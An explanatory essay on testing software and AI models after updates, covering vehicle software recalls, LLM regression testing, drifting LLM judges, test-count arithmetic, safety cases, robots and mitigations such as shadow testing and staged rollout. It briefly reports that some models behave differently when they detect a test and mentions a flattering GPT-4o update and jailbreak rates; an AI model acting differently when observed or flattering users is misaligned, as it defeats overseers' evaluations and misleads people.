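The Jeep update changed the telematics box, which connects the car to the mobile network. The box could then lose communication with the hybrid system's processor, which might reset while the car was moving and cut the drive power without warning. An engineer who considered only the telematics box's purpose might not have listed the drive system among the affected components. By 14 October 2025, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025). That is about one for every 120 affected cars within days. The carmaker stopped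 the power losses by changing a policy on its own servers while it worked on a permanent repair.

The rear-camera fault shows how far an update can spread before its maker notices a problem. An engineering car running Tesla's 2026.8.6 software displayed the camera image late, and Tesla stopped the rollout that day. Customers' cars with an older type of computer had already received the update, and their screens could stay blank for up to 11 seconds if the driver shifted into reverse soon after starting. Tesla released corrected software the next day, and more than 99.92% of the affected cars had received it by the time Tesla filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026).

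### A recall for software that no car was running

A recall does not always mean that an update caused the problem. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's robotaxis hit chains, gates and similar barriers in 16 incidents known to NHTSA, without injuring anyone. Waymo had been improving its software before NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. On 7 November 2024 it began releasing a version that made such collisions much less likely, and all its cars had it by 26 December.

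Waymo decided on the recall to meet its reporting obligations, more than four months after the software update had repaired the 1,212 vehicles in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Because the update was the remedy, anyone who counts software recalls to measure how often updates fail would wrongly include this case.

### When a driving system stops being narrow

Driving software has a much narrower purpose than a general-purpose model, but changing one part of it can still have surprising effects elsewhere. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

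That recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The older feature had not changed, so tests of it with the old predictions would have remained valid but missed the fault. The engineers needed to test the feature with the new predictions beside a stopped school bus.

Waymo's software had a prediction method that its engineers could identify as the cause. Causes are harder to isolate in software learned end to end, where a single neural network turns camera images into steering and braking commands. Tesla's 2024 release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving described such a network, which replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. If a carmaker retrains the network to brake earlier for pedestrians, there is no separate braking module to test, and the list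 of affected behaviours includes everything the network does. Engineers can still measure whether the car stops in time under each listed condition. They can also keep an emergency brake outside the network and test it in the older way.

Even a well-defined domain contains situations that nobody has listed. Waymo's cars were allowed on freeways, but in April 2026 six of them drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began updating the software on 16 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles. The single condition "freeways" included at least two kinds of construction zone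 that needed different tests.

In December 2025, Waymo described a foundation model that supports its driving software, its simulator and the system that evaluates its driving. Sharing a model may help all three improve together. But if the model has a blind spot about some kind of road user, the simulator might leave out those road users and the evaluator might miss the resulting driving mistakes.

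Carmakers also use general-purpose language models in cabin assistants. Volkswagen announced in January 2024 that it would add ChatGPT to its voice assistant, and General Motors said in October 2025 that it would bring Google's Gemini to its cars. An assistant that only answers questions cannot directly affect the brakes, but one that can change driving settings belongs in the impact analysis. If an assistant's model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can change the assistant's behaviour without sending anything to the car. Regulation 156 defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, so this change might not count as a vehicle update.

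## Why is a general-purpose model harder to test after a change?

A carmaker can usually say what its braking software must do, under which conditions, and which other parts of the car a change might affect. A model provider can rarely say the same about the applications that run on its model, because it has no complete list of them, they need different things from the model, and a change to the weights might affect any of them. Deciding what to test and how to judge the results is much harder than running the tests, which is quick and cheap.

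| Step | Emergency braking software | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| State the required behaviour | Stop before reaching an adult 25 metres ahead | Ask enough questions, which depends on the patient and the clinic |
| Find what the change affects | List the parts that share its images, chip or brake controller | Assume that any task may have changed |
| Choose inputs | Combine the listed speeds, road users, light and road surfaces | Sample from anything people might type |
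| Judge outputs | Measure the stopping distance | Read the replies, often with another model |
| Set a pass mark | Use a limit in metres | Choose an acceptable error rate for each use |
| Know the context | Use the stated operational design domain | Guess at thousands of products, most of them out of sight |

### What counts as a failure?

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives an example of a safety requirement for a self-driving car. The car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Testers with the same measurements will agree on whether the car complied, but two nurses who read the same intake conversation may disagree about whether the assistant asked enough questions.

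The clinic also can't just compare the new version's words with the old version's, because there are many good ways to ask about a head injury. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a fixed set of cases, made up of core tasks and past failures, after any change to the model or prompt, or a major change to the documents the system draws on. A case fails if the new output breaks a constraint, for instance by adding a factual error or weakening a refusal. The clinic might require every summary of a headache to state whether the patient has recently hit her head.

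A provider cannot impose that constraint on every application, because the coding tool and the bank's sorter work better without such questions. The provider therefore has to decide which application's requirement to prioritize.

Even with a clear requirement, one failed case is weak evidence of a fault. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) tested ten changes between GPT-3.5 models, now long out of date, on recognising toxic comments. Overall, 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. A rule that blocked a release after any such loss would block nearly every release. The paper therefore recommends testing groups of related cases, called "slices", and reporting a regression only when a slice's score falls by more than a set amount.

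### Where should testers look?

A change to the weights could affect any task, so testers have to guess which tasks the model now does worse. Two natural guesses would have worked badly on Ma and colleagues' models.

Testing only borderline cases, where a model's answers vary, would have missed most of the regressions that Ma and colleagues found. When they asked the models each question 20 times, 63.8% of the regressions were on texts for which the model gave the same answer every time.

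Testers also can't assume that an update will affect similar tasks in the same way. When the task was to label texts as toxic or not, the change from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy by an average of 11.8 percentage points on one set of online comments but lowered it by an average of 16.8 points on a set of discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The likely reason is that only 4.1% of the comments were toxic, compared with 42.5% of the GitHub discussions. If the new model labeled fewer texts as toxic, it would do better on the comments and worse on the discussions. Across all the updates, 90% of the regressions on GitHub discussions were on toxic ones, which fits this explanation. So a provider can test the right task and still get the wrong answer for a particular customer if it doesn't know what that customer's inputs look like.

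*CASPER* (2026) automates part of the testing after a change by grouping test cases into slices and choosing which to run first. It argues that a slice is useful only if the model does uniformly well or uniformly badly on it. This could save a developer a lot of time, but a slice can only contain cases somebody has collected.

### Who checks the answers?

Reading a million test conversations at one minute each would take a nurse more than eight years of full-time work, so providers and developers often use another language model as a judge. Replacing the judge can change the scores even when the answers are the same, as happened with the models that graded search results.

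In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. All five changes of version shifted the marks, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A school that changed versions between two terms could have seen its pupils' average fall by that much when their writing was no worse. Calibrating the model against essays that people had already marked removed almost all of the shift, but the models still disagreed about individual essays.

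A newer judge can also fail in a way that calibration cannot repair. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared successive versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30% changed. Its final scores were no longer useful, but it still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still helped separate good proposals from flawed ones. On code reviews, it could still tell good work from bad.

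Zhang and Yang's remedy depends on how the judge's scoring has changed. If every score has moved by a similar amount, the tester can recalibrate the judge. If the judge now ranks the answers differently, the tester has to score them all again. If the judge no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones, the tester should not use it. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 trial scores are enough to identify which change has happened.

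Suppose a provider updates a model and its judge in the same month, and the average score drops. The provider can have the new judge re-mark the old model's answers. If those marks are lower than before, the new judge caused at least part of the drop. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to separate the two causes in a continuous stream of results. Its experiment imitated an unannounced change in marking policy with an instruction to the judge to reserve the top mark for flawless work.

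Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that asking the same judge several times adds little when its errors are correlated. Newer judges were not reliably better either, as no step from one MiniMax release to the next gave a robust gain.

### How many tests are enough?

Car engineers can take many of their limits from regulations or physics. Khlaaf and West (2025) point out in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that there is no similar agreement on how often a general-purpose model may fail. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety targets may allow one dangerous failure in a million hours or operations, while jailbreaks succeed in tens of per cent of attempts in tests of language models. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the use. A jailbreak might make the bank's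 sorter produce a rude label, or lead the clinic's assistant to expose a patient's records.

Suppose the clinic decides that its assistant may leave out a reported head injury at most once in 10,000 conversations. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is

(1 − p)^n

If a model has probability p of failing each independent test, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 at this confidence level therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. A provider that tested 500 kinds of use separately would need about 15 million tests for every release. To show that each failure rate is below one in a million, it would need about 1.5 billion.

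Even a good model would fail some of these tests at the first attempt. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 for every use, a tenth of the limit. About 130 of the 500 uses would produce at least one failure in 30,000 tests. For a use with one failure, the provider would need about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000 to support the same claim.

Finding out whether a new version is worse than the old one takes a different calculation. To detect a change in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂, each version needs about

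n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

tests. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, n is about 7,700.

If the provider makes 500 such comparisons and nothing has changed, it should expect about 25 false alarms. About half of these will look like improvements. The provider can use a stricter threshold to reduce the chance of at least one false alarm to 5%, but each version then needs about 22,000 tests per use.

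Using the same inputs for both versions makes the comparison more efficient, because differences in difficulty between inputs cancel out. If a share b of the cases goes from right to wrong, a share c goes from wrong to right, and d is the difference between them, the number of cases needed is about

n = 7.85 × (b + c − d²) / d²

If 0.8% of cases get worse and 0.3% get better, the failure rate again rises by half a point, but the provider needs only about 3,400 cases. This saving is typical. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

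| Aim | Tests for one use | Tests for 500 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 without a failure | 15 million |
| Detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%, different inputs | 7,700 per version | 3.9 million per version |
| The same, with a 5% chance of any false alarm in 500 comparisons | 22,000 per version | 11 million per version |
| Detect the same rise with the same inputs, without that stricter threshold | 3,400 per version | 1.7 million per version |

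These figures assume that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the judge makes no mistakes. A provider could write 1,000 patient messages and have a model paraphrase each of them 30 times. If the results for paraphrases of the same message have a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 tests give only about as much information as 7,700 independent ones. Kotawala found a similar effect in the 12,000 or so questions of MMLU-Pro. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably, and the number rose to six after accounting for correlation between questions in the same subject.

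A judge that misses a fifth of failures at random raises the number of tests needed from 30,000 to 37,500. But if the judge never flags the model's failure to ask about head injuries, running more tests will not reveal that failure.

Pooling similar uses reduces the number of tests needed. Ten families of 50 uses each would need 300,000 tests instead of 15 million, but the average can hide a serious fault. If one use in a family fails once in 250 conversations and the other 49 never fail, the family's average is 1 in 12,500. The family meets the limit even though one use fails at 40 times the allowed rate. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, acknowledges this limitation. It draws formal conclusions only from results pooled across subjects, because a single subject has just 30 to 40 pairs of questions. For each subject, it gives only the result and a margin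 of error.

### Right once or right every time

A test that runs each case once can also make a model look more dependable than it is. If the new version fails a case one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and four runs still have a 66% chance of missing it.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of unreliability with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

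Much of this fall comes from multiplying probabilities. If four independent answers are each right 97% of the time, all four will be right only 88.5% of the time. But the same arithmetic applies in the clinic, where the assistant may have to get several steps right in a row to give the nurse a useful summary.

The scores are a poor estimate of how often models fail at ordinary work, because the researchers looked for embarrassing mistakes. They included an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an application that only reads text may do better. Kelly (2026) also reports in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that models improved significantly on the test over six months. Some improvement is expected on questions chosen because an earlier model got them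 wrong.

Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so even consistently good results may not carry over to real use.

### What each side knows

When the provider changes its rewards so that the model asks fewer questions, it does not know that fifty clinics depend on a question about falls. The clinics know how much that question matters, but they don't know that the rewards have changed. Choosing the right test requires both pieces of information, so neither side can do it alone.

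McDermid and colleagues at the University of York describe a similar split between two fields. Upstream safety is the provider's work on the model itself, including tests of its abilities, attempts to provoke harmful answers, and filters. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which starts with a hazard in a particular setting, such as a pump giving a patient the wrong dose, and works back to the faults that could cause it.

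Some engineering standards allow a company to analyse a component before it knows where customers will use it. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have a motor for each wheel, a motor for each front wheel plus one on the rear axle, or motors only at the back. The engineers had to consider every arrangement, which was more complicated than analysing a real car. The provider of a general-purpose model faces the same problem with thousands of applications, many of which do not exist when it releases the model.

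A developer who builds on a provider's model can't always tell why a test has started to fail. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) had several Claude models write short programs. One database function by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests a silent change to the provider's infrastructure, but ordinary random variation could have had the same effect, and the developer had no way to tell which was the cause. Other faults were easier to detect, such as when Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, which any program expecting Python would reject.

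McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream tests could identify general ways in which a model goes wrong, and that downstream engineers could then work out what each would mean in their own setting. Engineers already analyse chemical plants and other systems in a similar way, using prompts such as "omission" and "too much". If the provider reported that a new version asked fewer questions, the clinic could apply "omission" and consider which missing question would put a patient in the wrong queue. McDermid and colleagues call this idea speculative because it is hard to say exactly what a general-purpose model departs from when it goes wrong.

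Traditional safety engineering also lacks a complete method that providers could adopt. McDermid and colleagues say that it has historically concentrated on the decision to put a product into service and has scrutinized later updates less.

### Does a safety claim need a stated setting?

Khlaaf argues that a safety claim means little unless it is tied to where and how people will use the system. In her view, the lack of such an operating envelope has made the safety of general-purpose models intractable to evaluate, because they have too many applications, each with its own risks. She compares the problem to aviation, where an authority approves a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose. By this reasoning, developers should assess each intended use separately, even if the uses share a model.

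A common view in safety engineering is that a safety claim should be tied to the setting in which a system will be used. Ryan and McDermid (2024) write that every safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, should describe that setting. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, likewise tie a safety claim about an automated function to its intended context. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers of military AI agents may have to specify a bounded mission before they begin.

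Khlaaf adapts the operational design domain to AI by adding categories such as the users, the people affected, the routes data take in and out, and personal characteristics such as age and language. The clinic's domain might be adults with non-emergency symptoms who write in English, with a nurse reading every summary within an hour. After an update, the clinic would only have to show that the assistant still works for those patients under those conditions.

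The argument is convincing against a provider that calls a new version "safe" without saying for what, but less convincing as a reason to dismiss general tests. If a new version gives dangerous instructions twice as often as the old one, that is worth knowing even before anyone has listed its uses. Khlaaf's framework also leaves the likelihood of each hazard to future research, so a clinic with a well-defined envelope would still have to measure how often the assistant fails inside it.

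An envelope is also harder to enforce for a language model than for a driving system. A driving system can use a map to refuse to start outside its permitted area. The clinic's text box accepts any message, and a 14-year-old may not mention her age. If the clinic uses the same model to recognise messages outside the envelope, an update could weaken both that check and the assistant.

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Paterson, Ryan and colleagues (2025) propose a way to build one safety case for a whole system, whether its AI is narrow or general-purpose. McDermid and colleagues sketch a case with separate modules for the general-purpose model and for the system around it. After an update, the clinic might then keep its evidence that nurses read every summary and replace only its evidence about the model's replies. It would have to check that the two kinds of evidence were independent.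 For instance, a nurse may be less likely to notice an omission if the new summaries are better written.

### What makes a model easier to test

Many of these problems concern what to test. Once that is decided, a model is much easier to test than a car. It needs no test track, and a dangerous answer in a test hurts no one. If a short test conversation costs one US cent, 15 million of them cost $150,000, far less than building a leading model. If each takes ten seconds and the provider runs 10,000 at a time, they finish in a little over four hours.

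Large changes also take far fewer tests to detect than small ones. If the assistant used to ask about head injuries every time and now asks only half the time, the chance that 20 suitable test cases all miss the change is about one in a million. Sunkavalli tried a monitor that re-marked 20 essays after each change of judge. It detected four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. A few tests would have been enough to catch the update that broke the clinic's assistant, if the provider or the clinic had thought to check whether it still asked about head injuries.

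A provider can also ask a model to invent a thousand patients with different ages, symptoms and ways of writing, probably including some who have fallen off bicycles. But the model may fail to account for the same situations in the tests as in its answers to real patients. A developer can reduce this risk by adding cases from actual conversations or by using a different provider's model to write the tests, though models from different companies share many weaknesses.

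One test of a general disposition may also cover many uses. For example, a provider could test whether the model asks for a missing fact when a wrong guess would be dangerous. The result would be relevant to a clinic, a pharmacy and an electrician's help line, even if the provider didn't know they existed. Anthropic's experiments with Claude suggest that such dispositions exist, but also that good behaviour in situations similar to the training may not carry over to very different ones. A provider should therefore test a disposition in several very different settings before relying on it.

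A provider can undo a bad update much faster than a carmaker can replace a faulty part, which may take thousands of visits to a workshop. But being able to undo an update quickly only helps once someone has noticed the fault.

### One robot with both problems

A generalist robot follows ordinary spoken or written instructions to do many kinds of physical work, such as cooking, cleaning and repairs. It needs both the physical testing of a car and the open-ended testing of a language model. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) explains why the methods used for cars and for language models are not enough.

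Traditional robot safety defines physical states to avoid, such as a collision or too strong a grip, and engineers have good mathematical tools for this. But a robot can avoid all these states and still serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, leave a blanket on a heater, or mix bleach with ammonia when told to clean the kitchen. Whether an action is safe may also depend on the time. For example, switching off a building's electricity is safe only during planned maintenance. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such constraints.

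Robot makers often build on a language or vision model from another company, and may not be able to see all of its training data. Many of these models are too large to run entirely on the robot, so they run in a data centre, where an update could change how a robot handles a hot pan.

Physical testing also lacks the main advantage of testing a language model, which is speed. If a household task takes ten minutes, 30,000 trials of it take 5,000 hours. At that rate, 100 robots working day and night would need almost three years to test 500 tasks, and some of the trials would start fires or break things.

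Sinha and colleagues therefore expect developers to rely heavily on written questions and simulations, with a limited number of real trials. Written questions can test whether a model will say that peanuts are dangerous to some people, but not whether the robot will check the label on a jar. Simulators trained on recorded data are poor at predicting events missing from that data, including many of the rare accidents that testers most want to study.

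Some older methods still work. A separate controller can limit the robot's speed and force regardless of the model's commands, and engineers can retest that controller as they would a car's emergency brake. Sinha and colleagues warn that a mismatch between the model and the controller can cause unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone, so engineers also have to test the two together after each update. McDermid and colleagues add that the same humanoid robot needs different protections in different places. In a care home, it may have to limit its force whenever it touches a frail resident. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach. Testing the updated model in one place would therefore not show that the robot was safe in the other.

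## What can providers and developers do to limit the damage?

Developers can test each new version on their own cases before they switch to it. Providers can train a new version to keep more of the old version's correct answers, and can release it to a few users first. All of these measures miss some faults, and several reduce the update's benefits.

### The developer's own tests

A regression suite is a fixed set of cases that a developer reruns after every change. Ma and colleagues advised developers to test in groups, record the prompt version alongside the model version, and allow for random variation.

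Grouping test cases by type helps a developer find the fault. In one study, 21.6% of the toxic GitHub discussions attacked somebody's code, but these made up 33.3% of the toxic discussions that the model classified correctly before an update and incorrectly after it. An overall score would not have shown this difference.

Developers should keep old prompts, since one of them may suit the next model best. An update can help one prompt and hurt another, as happened with the models that graded search results. Between two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots, accuracy on online comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a plain instruction but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt also contained two examples. More than half of the updates had mixed effects like this.

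Random variation is harder to remove. *You've Changed* (2025), a paper on detecting changes in hosted models, notes that settings can make answers less random, but that many applications need the variety. Developers of those applications have to run each test case several times.

*CASPER* tested grouping on an AI agent that repairs software. It divided 500 real bug reports into groups of about ten and compared the results before and after four changes.

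| Change | Bugs fixed | Groups with more failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% to 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% to 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% to 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% to 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

After the first prompt change, which mainly reworded the instructions for submitting finished work, the agent fixed 29 fewer bugs. A developer's own edits therefore need the same tests as a provider's update. The last column probably overstates the damage, because a group was counted there after a single extra failure, and some of those failures may be due to chance. To save time, *CASPER* runs a few cases from each group on the new version and uses the results to decide which groups to test fully first. This found the damaged groups sooner than testing in random order did, although random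 order is a weak baseline.

*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that developers write a "production contract", which sets a minimum test result for each kind of risk. A "compatibility gate" then holds back any model version that misses a minimum until someone reviews it. For a coding assistant, the contract might require more than 95% of database programs to pass their tests, every JSON output to be valid, and no output to break a security rule.

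The paper's small trial used 25 prompts to compare Claude versions. Database and login code mostly stayed stable, but JSON output often changed, and a single average would have hidden that difference. The thresholds were based on intuition, and the trial used Claude's web interface instead of the API. Neither this trial nor *CASPER* measured how many bad updates a test suite keeps out of real products.

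### Training a new version to keep old answers

Some developers fit a base model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When the base model changes, they have to train a new adapter, which gets some questions wrong that the old one got right. MUSCLE, a method from Echterhoff and colleagues, trains the new adapter a second time to recover those correct answers.

At each token in the training examples, the software checks whether the model being trained would currently choose the correct token. If so, training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the ordinary new version; otherwise, it moves them towards those of the old version.

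The researchers tried this on four updates of small models and four tasks. The table shows some results for three of the tasks, with negative flips as a share of all items.

| Update and task | Accuracy without and with MUSCLE | Negative flips without and with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, everyday scenes | 72.9%, 79.5% | 10.3%, 6.1% |
| Llama 1 to 2, physical common sense | 74.8%, 79.3% | 11.6%, 7.6% |
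| Phi 1.5 to 2, school maths | 48.2%, 50.7% | 5.9%, 4.2% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, everyday scenes | 78.0%, 77.9% | 3.1%, 3.3% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school maths | 30.0%, 27.0% | 2.0%, 2.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a 40% cut in negative flips, comes from the first row. Part of that cut reflects a more accurate model. Total errors fell by about 24%, and if flips had fallen in the same proportion, they would have dropped to 7.8% instead of 6.1%. In the best result on the fourth task, summarising conversations, 39.7% of summaries matched the human-written one less well than before, down from 54.7%.

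MUSCLE works best when the two versions are about equally accurate. Copying a much weaker old model helps little and can do harm, as the last row shows. The method does not cover updates that change how text is split into tokens, such as Llama 2 to Llama 3. It may also pass on the old model's biases, a risk the researchers did not test. It needs the weights of both versions, so the clinic, which only sends prompts to a hosted model, cannot use it. A provider could, but only for tasks for which it has training examples.

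FlipGuard applies a similar idea when a provider trains a model on human preferences. It holds the model to its earlier behaviour only where the new answer scores worse than the old one. In the case described earlier, where a judge found about 24% of replies worse after training, Zhu and colleagues reduced that share to 20.5% with almost no change in the share of improved replies. With another training method on the same data, the share of worse replies fell from 32.2% to 28.3%, but the share of better replies also fell, from 50.0% to 44.1%.

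A simpler method, which Echterhoff and colleagues list among earlier work, is to mix the two versions' weights:

θ = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new

With α at 1 the result is the new model, and with α at 0.5 each weight is halfway between its old and new values. Mixing weights this way requires both versions to have the same structure, so it suits further training of one model better than a move to a new generation.

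More recent work deals with updates that add categories. Suppose a bank has trained its own model to sort letters into twelve departments and then adds three. A letter that clearly belonged to Mortgages may now be a borderline case because the new departments crowd the old ones. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) add a bonus to the new categories' scores during training and remove it afterwards, which leaves more room around the old categories. The model also learns from the correct answers of the old version and of a second new model trained in the ordinary way.

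This reduced negative flips from 14.0% to 9.3% on a standard set of small photographs, and from 9.2% to 6.1% on the larger ImageNet collection. Overall accuracy improved slightly. But the experiments covered only image classifiers, and the method requires training an additional model, which would be very expensive for a leading foundation model.

### Sending risky requests back to the old version

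A developer who can still use the old version could send it only the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that would identify those requests. They studied six updates of open models on two multiple-choice exams, two sets of maths problems and two sets of programming problems. They included the large jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as an extreme case.

Some of the signals used only one version of the model, such as the probability the new version gave its own answer (its confidence). Others compared the versions, for example by measuring how much the update changed the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. The researchers scored each signal by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen broken answer as riskier than a randomly chosen intact one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

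No signal worked everywhere. In the five ordinary updates, the new model's confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on one multiple-choice exam, but between 0.42 and 0.80 on a set of programming problems. Combining several comparisons of the two versions rarely beat the best single comparison.

These scores cover only questions that the old version answered correctly, and in live use nobody knows which those are. When Sheng and Lu included every question, the confidence scores on the exam fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong, where going back to the old version does not help.

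They then gave three examples of comparing the two versions to find the riskiest 10% of requests and sending those requests back to the old version. The numbers of lost gains below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Update and test | Broken answers repaired | Gains lost | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming | 5 of 17 | 2 | +1.8 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming | 8 of 26 | 8 | 0.0 points |
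| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school maths | 12 of 45 | About 16 | −0.3 points |

Only the first example produced a clear net gain, and that gain of 1.8 points amounts to three programming problems. Fallback discards the new version's improvements along with its mistakes. In the earlier example of 1,000 complaint letters, the update broke 60 answers and corrected 100. If the bank sends 100 random letters back to the old version, it can expect to repair 6 answers and lose 10 corrections. To repair more answers than it loses, it needs a signal that flags broken answers at more than about 1.7 times (100/60) the rate for corrected ones. A signal that measures only how much the versions differ will tend to flag both.

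The developer also has to keep the old version running and send every request to both versions to compare them. Most of the signals need a model's internal numbers, which hosted services don't usually provide. Sheng and Lu chose their signals after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse.

They also suggest sending risky cases to a person. This would suit the clinic better, because a nurse who sees both versions' replies can keep whichever is right.

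### Trying a new version on live traffic

In shadow testing, the new version receives copies of real requests, but users see only the old version's replies. This reveals inputs that nobody thought to put in the test suite. It works less well for conversations, because if the new version would have asked a different question, the patient's real answer does not fit it. The clinic can therefore compare only the next reply at each point. The clinic also pays for two replies to each message and needs permission to use patients' data this way.

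In a staged rollout, a small share of users get the new version first. Automatic rollback restores the old version when a measurement, such as the error rate, crosses a set limit.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested shadowing and rollback on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. The researchers created 18 good updates and 24 faulty ones. Initial checks let all the good updates through and blocked 18 of the faulty ones. The remaining updates then went through separate trials, shadow testing, and monitoring after activation.

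Shadow testing revealed 40% of the faults found in the trial and shadow stages, including every case in which the new software kept retrying a movement. This problem appeared only with live timing.

Over six rounds of updates, the researchers compared this process with never updating and with installing every update immediately.

| Policy | Tasks completed in the final round | Unsafe activations in the final round |
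|---|---|---|
| Never update | 65.5% | 0% |
| Install immediately | 72.9% | 60% |
| Check, shadow, monitor and roll back | 67.4% | 0% |

The paper calls the success rates of the last two policies comparable, but the careful one kept only 1.9 of the 7.4 points gained by installing everything. With 15 runs of each policy, that difference could be due to chance. The safety result is statistically stronger, but Qin and colleagues designed the faults to match what their checks measured, and real faults may be harder to catch.

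In simulation, rollback restored safe operation in about 80% of attempts. A real robot might do worse because its arm may be holding something, whereas the simulator can reset the arm instantly. Rolling back a hosted model is usually simpler, as long as the provider still serves the old snapshot, but it can't undo what has already happened to a patient whose summary went into the routine queue.

### What a small rollout cannot reveal

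Qin and colleagues give an example of a fault that ordinary monitoring would miss. A new version of the grasping software squeezes 40% harder and skips a check on the arm's alignment. It works faster and succeeds more often, so a system that tracks only speed and errors would approve it. But the rate of anomalies such as near-violations of the force limit rises from 5% to 18%. The intake assistant that stops asking questions would also look good, since its conversations are shorter and it still produces a tidy summary.

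Rare faults may not appear at all in a small sample. Suppose the clinic has 500 conversations a day and gives the new version 1% of them, or five. If one patient in 200 has a head injury to report and the new version fails to ask about half of these, the omission affects one conversation in 400. The chance of at least one case among the 70 conversations in two weeks is

1 − (1 − 1/400)^70 ≈ 16%

Somebody would then still have to notice it.

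A gradual rollout limits the damage only from faults that people can detect faster than the provider widens the release, and slow harm may come to light only after the rollout has finished. If the clinic takes a month on average to learn of a missed injury, and each unnoticed case has the same chance of surfacing every day, only about one case in ten will surface within three days. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days, and the problem became clear two days after that, so the gradual release protected hardly anyone.

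A small trial may also miss problems that depend on scale, such as the compiler bug in Claude's serving software or the overloaded telephone service that 100 clinics shared.

A provider also needs to include several kinds of application in the first group to receive an update, with extra supervision for the dangerous ones. The coding tool is a good early test because programmers often notice bad code within minutes, but a trial on coding tools alone would not reveal that the model had stopped asking patients about falls.

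### Chance, spread and duration

As a rough guide, the expected harm from an update is

chance of a fault × applications affected × days until repair × harm per application per day

The remedies act on different parts of this product.

| Remedy | What it mainly reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility training | Chance of a fault, for everyone who uses the model | More training, sometimes a smaller improvement |
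| Developer's suite and shadow tests | Chance that a fault reaches that developer's users | Writing cases, reviewing results, delay |
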